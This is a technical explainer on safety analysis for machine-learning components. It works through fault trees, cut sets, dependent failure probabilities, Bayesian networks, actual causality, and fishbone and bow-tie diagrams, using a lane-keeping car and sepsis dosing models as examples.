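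A watchdog that checks only whether outputs arrive would miss this fault. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the outputs from end to end. The car could regularly process a stored image with a known answer, but it would have to do so more than twice a second to detect a frozen output within the tolerance. A checksum on the stored weights takes less computation, but it would miss a fault in the accelerator's circuits.

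A check that looks only for infinite or undefined values would catch very little corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor running 63 small programs. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or undefined. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. The proportions may differ in a car's chip, but the check would still miss a zero or a plausible number inside the model.

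### Components that misread the output

The next component can misread a correct estimate. Rane warns that one converter produces models that output 8-bit codes, and that software gets the wrong values if it reads those codes as ordinary numbers. With the 40-metre range above, the component would store 0.90 metres as code 6, which the controller could read as six metres. Engineers can find this error by comparing the units, reference points and time stamps documented on each side of the interface, then sending a known distance through the running interface.

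Confidence scores are easier to misread because the numbers look reasonable. The controller's designers might accept any estimate with a confidence of 0.9, assuming that 90% of such estimates are within tolerance, when only 70% are. To check, engineers can group recorded estimates by confidence and count how many in each group are within tolerance. The estimates should come from the converted model, because conversion can change the scores.

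The same assumption can affect whether a function switches on. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a hands-off driving function that activates when the perception system classifies the road as suitable with high confidence. If the classification is wrong, the driver may let go of the wheel on a road where the driver still needs to steer.

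### Aviation's separate check on the deployed model

Aviation guidance separates verification of the trained model from verification of the deployed model. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops ML for aircraft, describes a W-shaped process. Developers verify the trained model, then implement it and verify the result, called the inference model. EASA's concept paper on AI also lists these as separate steps. If the lane-keeping model passed the first check but failed the second on the same images, the engineers would look for the cause in the conversion or the hardware and would not need to collect more training images.

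The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines an "ML constituent" as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a single entity, so they are less likely to overlook pre-processing. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and its supporting hardware as subject to random failures.

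That rule is hard to apply to Rane's 8-bit models, which differed from the originals on 2% to 4% of images even though they had no bugs. Whether such a model is correct depends on how much difference the requirements allow, so developers should set that limit before they convert the model.

The standard, ED-324, was still unpublished in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, six months later than the date in the 2025 presentation. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. According to the presentation, the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment and excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels.

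European regulation is also unfinished. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply it to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on a new issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. Developers therefore have to justify their own way of comparing the two models.

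### Changes after release

A car that was safe at release can become unsafe because the road, the car or the mix of inputs has changed. The change itself happens in operation, but the team still has to decide which stage of development to revisit. It can do so in three steps:

1. Compare the car with its release record, including the camera's type and alignment, the software versions and the model file. If an unapproved difference explains the error, the cause belongs to the implementation stage.
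2. If nothing relevant differs, replay the camera recordings through the original trained model with the original pre-processing. If these estimates are within tolerance but the car's were not, the cause again belongs to implementation.
3. If the original model is wrong too, check the requirements. If they do not cover the condition, the cause belongs to the specification stage. If they do, it belongs to the learning stage.

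The camera's alignment has to be checked before the original model is tested on the recordings, because a misaligned camera also spoils the recordings, and the model would fail on them and appear to be at fault. Finding the cause also depends on good records. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends configuration control over hardware, software, data and third-party libraries.

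Suppose a road authority starts painting temporary lines in orange, but the requirements mention only white and yellow. The original model fails on the recordings, so step 3 leads to the specification.

If a workshop installs a replacement camera that has a wider lens, the team finds the difference in step 1. If the manufacturer approved that lens without setting any requirement for replacement cameras, the specification also has a gap, and the team should record both causes.

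Drift is harder to notice because no single event reveals it. For example, road markings might gradually fade as an authority repaints them less often. If the requirements cover faded markings but few training images show them, the cause belongs to the learning stage. Software can estimate such a shift while the car is driving, but the team still has to measure whether the distance errors have grown beyond the tolerance.

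## Drawing a fault tree and estimating probabilities

The analysts now have a list of causes from every stage of development, but the list does not show which causes could produce a lane departure alone and which could do so only in combination with others. A fault tree is a diagram that shows this by working back from one unwanted event through the combinations of causes that lead to it. If the analysts can assign probabilities to those causes, they can also estimate how often the event will happen.

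### Building the tree

Suppose the lane-keeping car has a monitor, a separate program that checks the distance estimate and hands control back to the driver when it finds an error. To keep the example small, assume that the driver always takes over in time. The analysts build the tree in four steps:

1. **Choose the top event.** It should be specific enough that everybody would agree whether it has happened. "Lane keeping fails" is too vague, because it covers both a car that crosses the line and a function that switches itself off. "The car leaves its lane unintentionally while lane keeping is on" is better.
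2. **Ask for its immediate causes.** These are the last things to go wrong before the event. Either the controller used an estimate measured from an old marking and the monitor did not object, or it used an estimate spoiled by an undetected camera fault. An analyst who jumped straight to "too few training images" would leave out the monitor.
3. **Join the causes with a gate.** An AND gate means that all of them must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough.
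4. **Repeat for each cause** until only basic events remain, which the team does not break down any further.

```
              Unintended lane departure
                         |
                         OR
                   /           \
      Undetected error         Undetected
      from old marking         camera fault
              |
             AND
       /      |       \
     Old    Model     Monitor
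  marking   follows   misses
    met     it        the error
```

The team can stop expanding a branch wherever it has evidence for a probability. Process errors, such as the incomplete data request, have no hourly rate, so they make poor basic events. The tree should instead contain the event "model follows it", linked to the process error in the team's other table.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates perception errors that make a dangerous situation look safe, so that a car fails to brake, from errors that make a safe situation look dangerous and cause unwanted braking. The two kinds of error need separate fault trees because they lead to different top events.

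*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds a useful step at the end of each branch, listing the operating conditions that affect the basic event. In its valet-parking example, the conditions that affect obstacle detection include rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, speed and the shape of the road. A team that has already completed a HAZOP can start from its results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* turns each HAZOP cause and its consequence into a chain of events, and each chain becomes one path through the tree.

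### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if the top event would no longer follow after removing any one of them. The lane-keeping tree has two minimal cut sets:

- {undetected camera fault}
- {old marking met, model follows it, monitor misses the error}

All four events together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one. To find the minimal sets in a larger tree, analysts expand it from the top. Each input to an OR gate starts a new set, and each AND gate adds all its inputs to the same set. The analysts then delete any set that contains a smaller one.

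The camera fault can cause the hazard by itself, so it deserves attention even if it is rare. The other set requires three events, but the next calculation shows that a set of three is not always less likely than a set of one.

A standard fault tree uses only AND and OR, so it assumes that an extra failure can never make the system safer. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, call such trees coherent. Distance errors can break this assumption. If a misaligned camera shifts the estimate 0.15 metres one way and a cropping bug shifts it 0.15 metres the other way (illustrative figures), the errors cancel and the car drives normally. Realigning the camera then leaves the cropping error uncorrected, but a standard tree would treat that repair as an improvement.

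### From gates to numbers

For two events A and B, the gates correspond to these formulas:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If the events are independent, it equals P(B), and the probability at an AND gate is P(A) × P(B). If they are dependent, that product can be too low by a factor of thousands. Independence matters much less at an OR gate, because the sum P(A) + P(B) is never too low and is nearly exact for rare events.

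Only one input to an AND gate can be an hourly rate. The others have to be probabilities per occasion, since multiplying two hourly rates would give a result per hour squared.

In the lane-keeping tree (all numbers illustrative), the car meets old markings 0.02 times an hour, or once in 50 hours of driving. The model follows them in 1% of these encounters, and the monitor misses 5% of the resulting errors:

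0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001 per hour

The three-event cut set contributes 1 in 100,000 per hour. Undetected camera faults, the single-event cut set, add a tenth as much, or 1 in a million. The total is 0.000011 per hour, or one departure in about 91,000 hours. Halving the rate of camera faults would reduce the total by less than 5%.

### When the monitor shares the model's weakness

The 5% in this calculation has to be the monitor's miss rate for errors that the model really makes. Suppose the engineers measured it by adding random errors to good estimates, but the monitor learned from the same images as the model. Neither has seen many roadworks, so the monitor is likely to accept the old line as well. If it misses half of these errors, the calculation becomes:

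0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.000001 = 0.000101 per hour

The total has risen about ninefold, to one departure in about 9,900 hours, although the tree looks the same. The shared training data are a common cause, meaning a single cause that defeats several parts or barriers assumed to fail independently.

Analysts can draw some common causes as events in the tree. If two processors share a power supply, a traditional tree repeats "power supply fails" under each processor, and a reader may mistake the two boxes for separate events. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes component fault trees, which show the power supply once with a path to each processor. A gap in training data shared by the model and the monitor is harder to draw because it is a permanent property of both programs rather than an event. A practical solution is to include its effect in P(B | A) by testing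 the monitor on the model's own errors.

Independence greatly reduces the evidence designers need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that one direct way of validating a car's sensing would amount to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It instead assumes that errors in different sensing systems are nearly independent, and argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. That assumption may be reasonable for sensors that work on different physical principles, but it is a poor one for two models that process the same camera images.

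### Why frame errors do not multiply

The same mistake has an even larger effect when analysts multiply error probabilities over time. Suppose the distance estimate is wrong in 1% of frames, and the car leaves its lane after 15 wrong frames in a row, or 0.6 seconds. The probability that any given 15 consecutive frames are all wrong would be 0.01¹⁵, or 10⁻³⁰, if the errors were independent, but 1% if they were fully dependent, so that one wrong frame meant all 15 were wrong.

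The true probability is between these figures, but probably much nearer to 1%, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), overestimates of distance are likely to be positively correlated when they are close together in time. If a wrong frame is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability of 15 wrong frames in a row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.2%.

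*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another car that it sometimes failed to detect. Detecting the lead car in a larger share of frames reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect on collisions.

The lane-keeping tree avoids the problem by counting encounters. "The model follows the old marking in 1% of encounters" refers to an error that lasts long enough to matter, so analysts don't have to multiply per-frame probabilities. If they only have data on single frames, they have to justify the step from frames to sequences. *The missing link* (2021) does this in a safety case for a car turning left across traffic, where repeated position errors can produce a wrong speed estimate for the oncoming vehicle. A "linking expression" puts an upper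 limit on the probability of the dangerous sequence, based on the probabilities of patterns of frame errors. The expression may differ between conditions, since fog and darkness may produce errors that last for different lengths of time.

### Deriving performance targets from a tree

Engineers can also work down the tree, from a tolerable rate for the top event to the performance the model must achieve. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

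The top event is a malfunction of the alert. Its causes include a malfunction of the cockpit display, random hardware failures and a malfunction of the ML component that detects the signs. Pai follows normal aviation practice and leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree, but includes a basic event for insufficient performance of the ML component. Pai also corrects an earlier tree for the same system, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, because a system that is switched on and working can also fail to give an alert.

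The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The tree allows failures to detect a sign a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The component has time to process 12 images of each sign. It confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses are enough for a failure.
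3. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

   P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
4. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, so the model must detect the sign in at least 90% of images.

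At a miss rate of exactly 0.1, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. Pai reports that the earlier analysis instead used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with only five detections needed. The binomial formula gives that combination a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

Step 3 multiplies the error rates for individual images, which assumes independence, but Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. If one miss meant that the model missed all 12 images, a miss rate of 0.1 would make the component fail in 10% of cases, or 500 times the target. As a more realistic illustration, suppose 2% of signs are so dirty that the model never detects them, and it misses the others in about 8% of images. The average miss rate is still about 0.1, but the component fails at least 2% of the time, which is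 100 times the target.

Pai replies that the formula is for setting requirements, and that engineers must still verify the finished component by testing it on real, correlated sequences against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component in the dirty-signs example would fail that test. This is a fair answer, but it makes the 90% figure only a design guide. Pai goes too far in arguing that the derived requirements are the "tolerable worst-case", because real behaviour can be much worse than the independent errors assumed for the 90% figure. A safety case that reported only that figure would show very little about missed signs.

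### Whether insufficient performance can have a rate

Pai's tree depends on giving a trained model a probability of failure. Khlaaf objects that models do not fail at random. Once a model has stopped learning, it always gives the same output for the same input, so if it follows an old marking in one image, it will do so every time it is given that image. The recommended aviation practice also reserves basic events for hardware failures.

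Pai replies that the model may be deterministic but its inputs are not. Each input *x* occurs in operation with some probability, and the model is either right or wrong about it:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

Here 1(x) is 1 if the model is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right. The sum is the long-run share of inputs on which the model fails. The randomness comes from which inputs occur on the road, just as a lottery ticket drawn at random has a probability of winning even when the list of winning numbers is fixed.

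Such a rate can also change while the model stays the same, because P(x) in the formula describes the surroundings. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses a similar definition and gives an example with a small artificial dataset. The classifier's estimated error rate was 0.30% when all regions of the input space were weighted equally, but 0.49% when they were weighted by how often inputs occurred in each. The second estimate was higher because the classifier's mistakes lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were common.

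On balance, a rate for insufficient performance can be meaningful, but only for a stated mix of conditions and a stated unit, such as encounters with old markings on German motorways. The rate does not transfer to another country, and it stops being valid when road authorities change how they remove old lines. Encounters on different roads are much closer to independent than successive frames are, so a rate per encounter is easier to defend than a rate per frame.

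### A rate for each operating situation

An average over all conditions can obscure poor performance in some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy and night", and estimate a component's performance separately in each. They tested the method on an object detector, using 10,000 road images. Overall, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its recall was 0.653. Recall was 0.650 on clear days and 0.581 on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only five of 22 people.

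For each situation, the method calculates an estimate and an uncertainty:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (cases + 2)

For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall is 6/24 = 0.25 and the uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083. The pooled figure has an uncertainty of only 0.0001, so an engineer who saw only that figure would be very confident in a number that does not describe foggy mornings. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme conclusions from tiny samples. For example, the test images contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the method estimates a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67.

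Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is low and the estimate is well established, and testing more where recall looks adequate but the estimate is uncertain. They put the foggy mornings in the group that looks adequate, which is odd for a recall of 0.25. Excluding such conditions from the operational design domain until there is more data would be more sensible.

The situations in CUBICS can become branches of a fault tree, although CUBICS does not use fault trees. The next table divides the encounters with old markings in this way. The averages across all encounters are still 1% for the model and 5% for the monitor.

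| Situation | Encounters per hour | Model follows old marking | Monitor misses error | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and dark | 0.002 | 8.2% | 32% | 0.0000525 |
| All other conditions | 0.018 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.0000007 |
| Calculated from averages | 0.02 | 1% | 5% | 0.00001 |

The rates for the two situations add up to about 0.000053 per hour, more than five times the figure calculated from the averages. Multiplying the two averages underestimates the rate because wet, dark roads make the model fail more often and also make the monitor less likely to detect the failure.

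Teams can't keep dividing situations indefinitely, because ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which will have little or no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that failures can still cluster within a situation, such as among pedestrians in dark clothing at night. The method also can't estimate performance in conditions nobody has listed.

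### Bayesian networks for graded and dependent causes

A fault tree treats each event as something that either happens or does not, and it has no convenient way to show that rain affects several events to different degrees. A Bayesian network can do both. It is a causal graph like the one for roadworks, with a table of probabilities for each node:

```
            Wet and dark
            /          \
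           v            v
   Model follows     Monitor would
   old marking       miss the error
            \          /
             v        v
          Undetected error
```

The tables for the two middle nodes contain the percentages from the situations above. Adding over the two situations gives the correct 0.000053 per hour. The network also gives the probability of each situation once an error has occurred. Only 10% of encounters are wet and dark, but if an undetected error has occurred, the probability that the road was wet and dark is about 99%. A third level of rain would add another row to each table.

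Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance explain how to convert an existing fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a node, each link becomes an arrow, and each gate becomes a probability table. They calculate the output probability of an AND gate by multiplying its input probabilities, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. A team that wants to include dependence should instead give the output a probability of 1 when all the inputs occur and 0 otherwise, and use arrows to show what the inputs have in common. Experts usually fill in the other tables first, and the team can refine them with data from simulation or operation.

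*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network while vehicles are driving. The paper simulates a platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human-driven one at short distances. A model reads speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training images of the sign the model reports. SafeML measures how far the distribution of the image's pixel values would have to shift to match the training data. It flags the image as unreliable if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors to assign probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

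In one test, the model misread a sign while speed and distance were normal. SafeML flagged the image, and "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, at 54%. The vehicle would then switch to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the network still gave the highest probability to "fully safe" in some cases where the model had misread the sign.

A safety case should not present the 54% as a measured probability, because the network's outputs follow from the tables that the designers chose. Across eight flagged images, the network gave "critical ML failure" only two values, 54% when the vehicle was below the speed limit that the model had read and 42% when it was above. These values were the same whether the model had misread the sign or had read it correctly and SafeML had raised a false alarm. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on misread signs, so their results do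 not establish how often SafeML would interrupt normal driving. They also report that SafeML missed some errors. In the lane-keeping car, a check on pixel values might detect darkness or glare, but it could easily accept a clear daytime image with an old white line.

### Which events caused a particular failure

A fault tree describes how a failure could happen. After an accident, investigators want to know which of the events that occurred caused it, since some may have been irrelevant. Caltais and colleagues apply Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which is based on whether the failure would still have happened without a given event. That test alone works poorly when a failure has two sufficient causes, so the theory has three versions, called original, updated and modified.

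Consider three accidents in the lane-keeping tree:

- **The car meets an old marking, the model follows it and the monitor misses the error.** All three events are causes under every version, since the absence of any one would have prevented the departure.
- **The model follows an old marking and the monitor would have caught the error, but the camera has an undetected fault.** Only the camera fault is a cause. An investigator who found an old line at the scene could easily blame it by mistake.
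- **All four events occur.** The original and updated versions count each of them as a cause. The modified version looks for the smallest groups whose absence would have prevented the failure, so each cause is a pair made up of the camera fault and one of the other three events. Repairing only the camera would not have kept the car in its lane.

These answers follow a general result. Under the original and updated versions, when all the events in a minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is a cause of the failure. No other event is a cause in a tree like this one, where no event feeds two gates. Other events can be causes when a shared power supply or another common cause feeds several gates.

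The way analysts draw the tree can change which failures count as causes. Caltais and colleagues describe a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish when members of the public or the operator see them on a camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. In a tree drawn directly from this description, the public's failure is not a cause. An equivalent tree could require two conditions at once, "electricity or public fails" and "electricity or operator fails". This tree has the same minimal cut sets, but the public's failure counts as a cause in it under the original version of the definition of cause.

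Caltais and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that the boxes between the basic events and the top event represent real events that somebody could influence. The difference is still awkward for an accident investigation, because two teams with the same facts could blame different people. The modified version avoids this problem for basic events, because its answer depends only on which combinations of them make the system fail.

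## Drawing bow-tie and fishbone diagrams

To draw a fault tree, a team has to state exactly which events combine to produce a failure, and early in a project nobody may know that. A fishbone diagram is a quicker way to collect suspected causes. A bow-tie diagram then shows which barriers lie between those causes and harm.

### Collecting causes on a fishbone

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe the fishbone in a review of techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries. The team writes the unwanted event at the head of the fish, draws a spine behind it and adds a bone for each category of cause. It then asks "why?" about each cause, and about each answer, until the answers stop being useful. Common categories include people, equipment and methods. In the original version, which manufacturers used to control product quality, the bones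 were the steps of making the product, from left to right. That version suits an ML component:

```
  Specification            Implementation
        \                        \
         \                        \
----------+-----------+------------+-----------+----> Unintended
                     /                        /       lane departure
                    /                        /
                Learning                Operation
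```

The completed diagram would have the following illustrative entries. On paper, each answer to "why?" is a smaller bone attached to the one before.

| Branch | Cause | Why? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No requirement sets which line to follow at roadworks | The operational design domain omits roadworks | Its authors listed road types and weather, but not temporary layouts |
| Specification | The requirement limits only the average error | Its author chose a standard score | Nobody had derived a tolerance from the lane width |
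| Learning | The training set has few old markings | The data request set no minimum | The team wrote the request before the roadworks requirement existed |
| Learning | The labels measure to the far edge of the line | The labelling instructions name no edge | Nobody tried them out on sample images |
| Implementation | The car's software crops images five pixels too far left | Two teams wrote the cropping code separately | No test compared their results |
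| Implementation | Estimates reach the controller 0.1 seconds late | The model runs on a slower processor | The car's software lacks a library |
| Operation | An old white line remains visible | The road crew removed it badly | The new layout was due to last only a few nights |
| Operation | The camera points to one side | A workshop replaced the windscreen | The repair instructions omit realignment |

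A team can fill in a fishbone diagram in one meeting, and a road engineer can contribute without knowing anything about neural networks. But the fishbone has no equivalent of an AND gate. The old white line and the shortage of training images together cause a departure, but the diagram puts them on separate bones, as if either were enough. The diagram also leaves out probabilities and the order of events, so it cannot show whether the driver let go of the wheel before or after the estimate went wrong.

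Koessler and Schuett add that the fishbone leaves out feedback loops, such as when one bad distance estimate can lead to another as the car drifts. They also warn that a team will miss every cause in a category it forgot to include, and that asking "why?" may only help people organise what they already know.

Causes that span two stages are a particular problem for ML. For example, the late roadworks requirement that left the data request incomplete belongs to both specification and learning. The team will count it twice if both groups record it, or miss it if each group leaves it to the other. Giving every cause a number, and writing the same number on both branches, prevents double counting. Somebody has to compare the two branches to find causes that neither group recorded.

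### The parts of a bow-tie

A bow-tie has threats on the left, the top event in the middle and consequences on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a fault tree of causes joined to an event tree of consequences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an event tree as a map of the possible outcomes of one initiating event, which depend on whether each later safety function works.

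Prevention barriers lie on the lines from the threats to the top event, and mitigation barriers on the lines from the top event to the consequences. A condition that weakens a barrier hangs below it. Older guides call this an escalation factor, while CCPS, the American chemical industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety, prefers "degradation factor" in the book on bow-ties that it wrote with Britain's Energy Institute. A simplified bow-tie for lane keeping looks like this:

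```
Model follows --[Radar check]--+                +--[Driver steers back]-- Collision
old marking           |        |                |                         with a lorry
                 distracted    |   Unintended   |
                   driver      +-lane departure-+
                               |                |
Camera fault ---[Image check]--+                +--[Crash barrier]------- Car leaves road
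```

CCPS uses "hazard" to mean the activity or material that could do harm, such as driving with lane keeping on, and calls the loss of control the "top event". The rest of this account calls unintended lane departure the hazard, but in the bow-tie it is the top event.

### From fishbone to bow-tie

The team can convert the fishbone in five steps:

1. **Move the head to the centre, and check that it is not already an accident.** According to DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation safety authority, an engine failure can be a top event because controls may still prevent a crash. "Fatal collision" would be too late, because it leaves no room for mitigation.
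2. **Turn events in operation into threats.** "The model follows an old marking" can start a departure, so it gets its own line. "The data request set no minimum" cannot start one on any particular day. It explains the threat, and the team should record it with the threat or in a second bow-tie about the model.
3. **Add the consequences.** The fishbone has none, so this part is new work.
4. **Propose barriers for each line and test them.**
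5. **Look for whatever could weaken the surviving barriers.** Some fishbone entries reappear here. If the developers trained a monitor on the same images as the model, the shortage of old markings weakens the monitor as well as causing the threat.

A team that has already done a HAZOP can start from those results instead. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) uses HAZOP to find deviations and their causes, then a bow-tie to relate them to barriers.

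### Tests for a real barrier

Without strict rules, almost any good practice can end up on the diagram as a barrier. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) show a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. They warn that such numbers give managers a false sense of security. With proper rules, they expect one to five barriers on each threat line.

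The rules for bow-tie diagrams require each barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A prevention barrier is effective if it can stop the threat completely by itself, although CCPS allows a mitigation barrier to only reduce the harm. A barrier is independent if it does not fail because of the threat or for the same reason as another barrier on the line. It is auditable if someone can check that it works.

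An active barrier must detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A warning lamp only detects the problem, so it doesn't count as a barrier unless the analysis also includes a driver who notices the lamp and has time to steer.

Here are four candidates for the line that begins with the model following an old marking:

| Candidate | Can it stop the departure alone? | Is it independent? | Can somebody check it? | Result |
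|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on the model's images | Yes, when it detects the error | No, it has the same gap in its data | Yes | Reject |
| Comparison with a stored map | No, if the map predates the roadworks | Yes | Yes | Reject for this threat |
| Driver training | No | Yes | Yes | Reject, but it supports the driver |
| Radar check that detects cones and hands over to the driver | Yes, if the driver responds in time | Largely, because radar does not depend on paint or light | Yes, on a test track | Accept |

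The first test concerns what a barrier can do when it works, not how often it works. Johnson and colleagues likewise distinguish a barrier's designed strength from its present condition. They recommend simple colours for the condition and advise against numerical scores, which some companies tried and dropped.

Training, audits and maintenance affect many barriers but don't directly stop any threat. Johnson and colleagues would leave most of them to the company's management system and show only the most relevant ones in the diagram as degradation controls, which keep a barrier from weakening. In the lane-keeping car, a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road could be a degradation control for the handover.

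Even a bow-tie with sound barriers simplifies the causes because, as Koessler and Schuett point out, it ignores interactions between them. The rounding error and processing delay that together exceeded the lane-keeping tolerance would appear as two separate threats, and an analyst checking one line at a time could dismiss both.

### A bow-tie for sudden changes in drug dose

In the University of York doctoral thesis *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) used bow-ties to trace a hospital hazard back to the design of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the planned workflow, a doctor chooses a dose, sees the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision,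 and a nurse then gives the drug.

The hazard was a sudden change between one vasopressor dose and the next. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two ML engineers worked backwards through the workflow using guide words such as "omission" and "incorrect". They found 19 causes, including a kinked drip line, a nurse's calculation error and a doctor who trusts the agent too readily.

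Five of the causes concerned the design and training of the model:

- The patient features were insufficient for the decision.
- The reward function was too coarse.
- The cost function, which training minimises, was inappropriate.
- The hyperparameters were poorly tuned.
- The training data were inappropriate.

Jia drew two linked bow-ties. In the first, these five causes are the threats and the top event is "RL agent recommends a sharp change in dose". The barriers are groups of controls for data preparation, design and evaluation. In the second, the sharp recommendation is itself a threat, along with the kinked line and the other causes, and the top event is a sudden change in the dose the patient receives. Its barriers include the pump's alarm, the nurse's practice of referring doubts back to the doctor, and a ranking of the patient features that influence the agent.

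Jia then tested a slightly adapted version of an existing model on the records of 2,160 patients. A dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute counted as large, which in practice meant a jump between no vasopressor and the highest of the model's four dose bands. Clinicians had made a large change for 3% of the patients, but the model recommended one for 35%.

Jia then gave the model a new input, the change relative to the previous dose, and added a penalty to the cost function for changes above 0.75. Jia included the penalty in the first bow-tie as a control against the threat of an inappropriate cost function. The share of patients with a large change fell to 8%. The estimated benefit of treatment also fell, from 10.9 to 8.07 on the model's reward scale, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. The safer model therefore lost about three-quarters of the original's estimated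 advantage over the clinicians.

Jia concluded that the model now met the requirement for sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". That is debatable, because the model's rate of 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate and the requirement does not define "close" numerically.

The barriers in the first bow-tie would also fail the tests that Johnson and colleagues propose. Better design and evaluation make a bad recommendation less likely, but they cannot stop one the agent has already made. The patient then depends on the doctor and the nurse, and the doctor's excessive trust in the agent is one of the 19 causes. A software limit that blocked any large change until a second doctor confirmed it would be a much stronger candidate for a barrier.

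### Later work on sepsis treatment

A year after the thesis, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to four dangerous decisions by another sepsis model, the AI Clinician. One was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. The team added a 30-point penalty for each such decision to the reward function and retrained the model. The retrained model made 12% fewer of these decisions than clinicians had, compared with 6% fewer before retraining.

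The team measured this improvement on the same four scenarios it had penalised, so the result doesn't show whether other dangers increased. The scenarios may also be too broad. In the low-blood-pressure scenario, clinicians had made the "unsafe" choice 54% of the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest the clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) adds minimum levels for blood oxygen and urine output. It also guards against combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare in the training data, a danger that a penalty on known bad decisions would miss.

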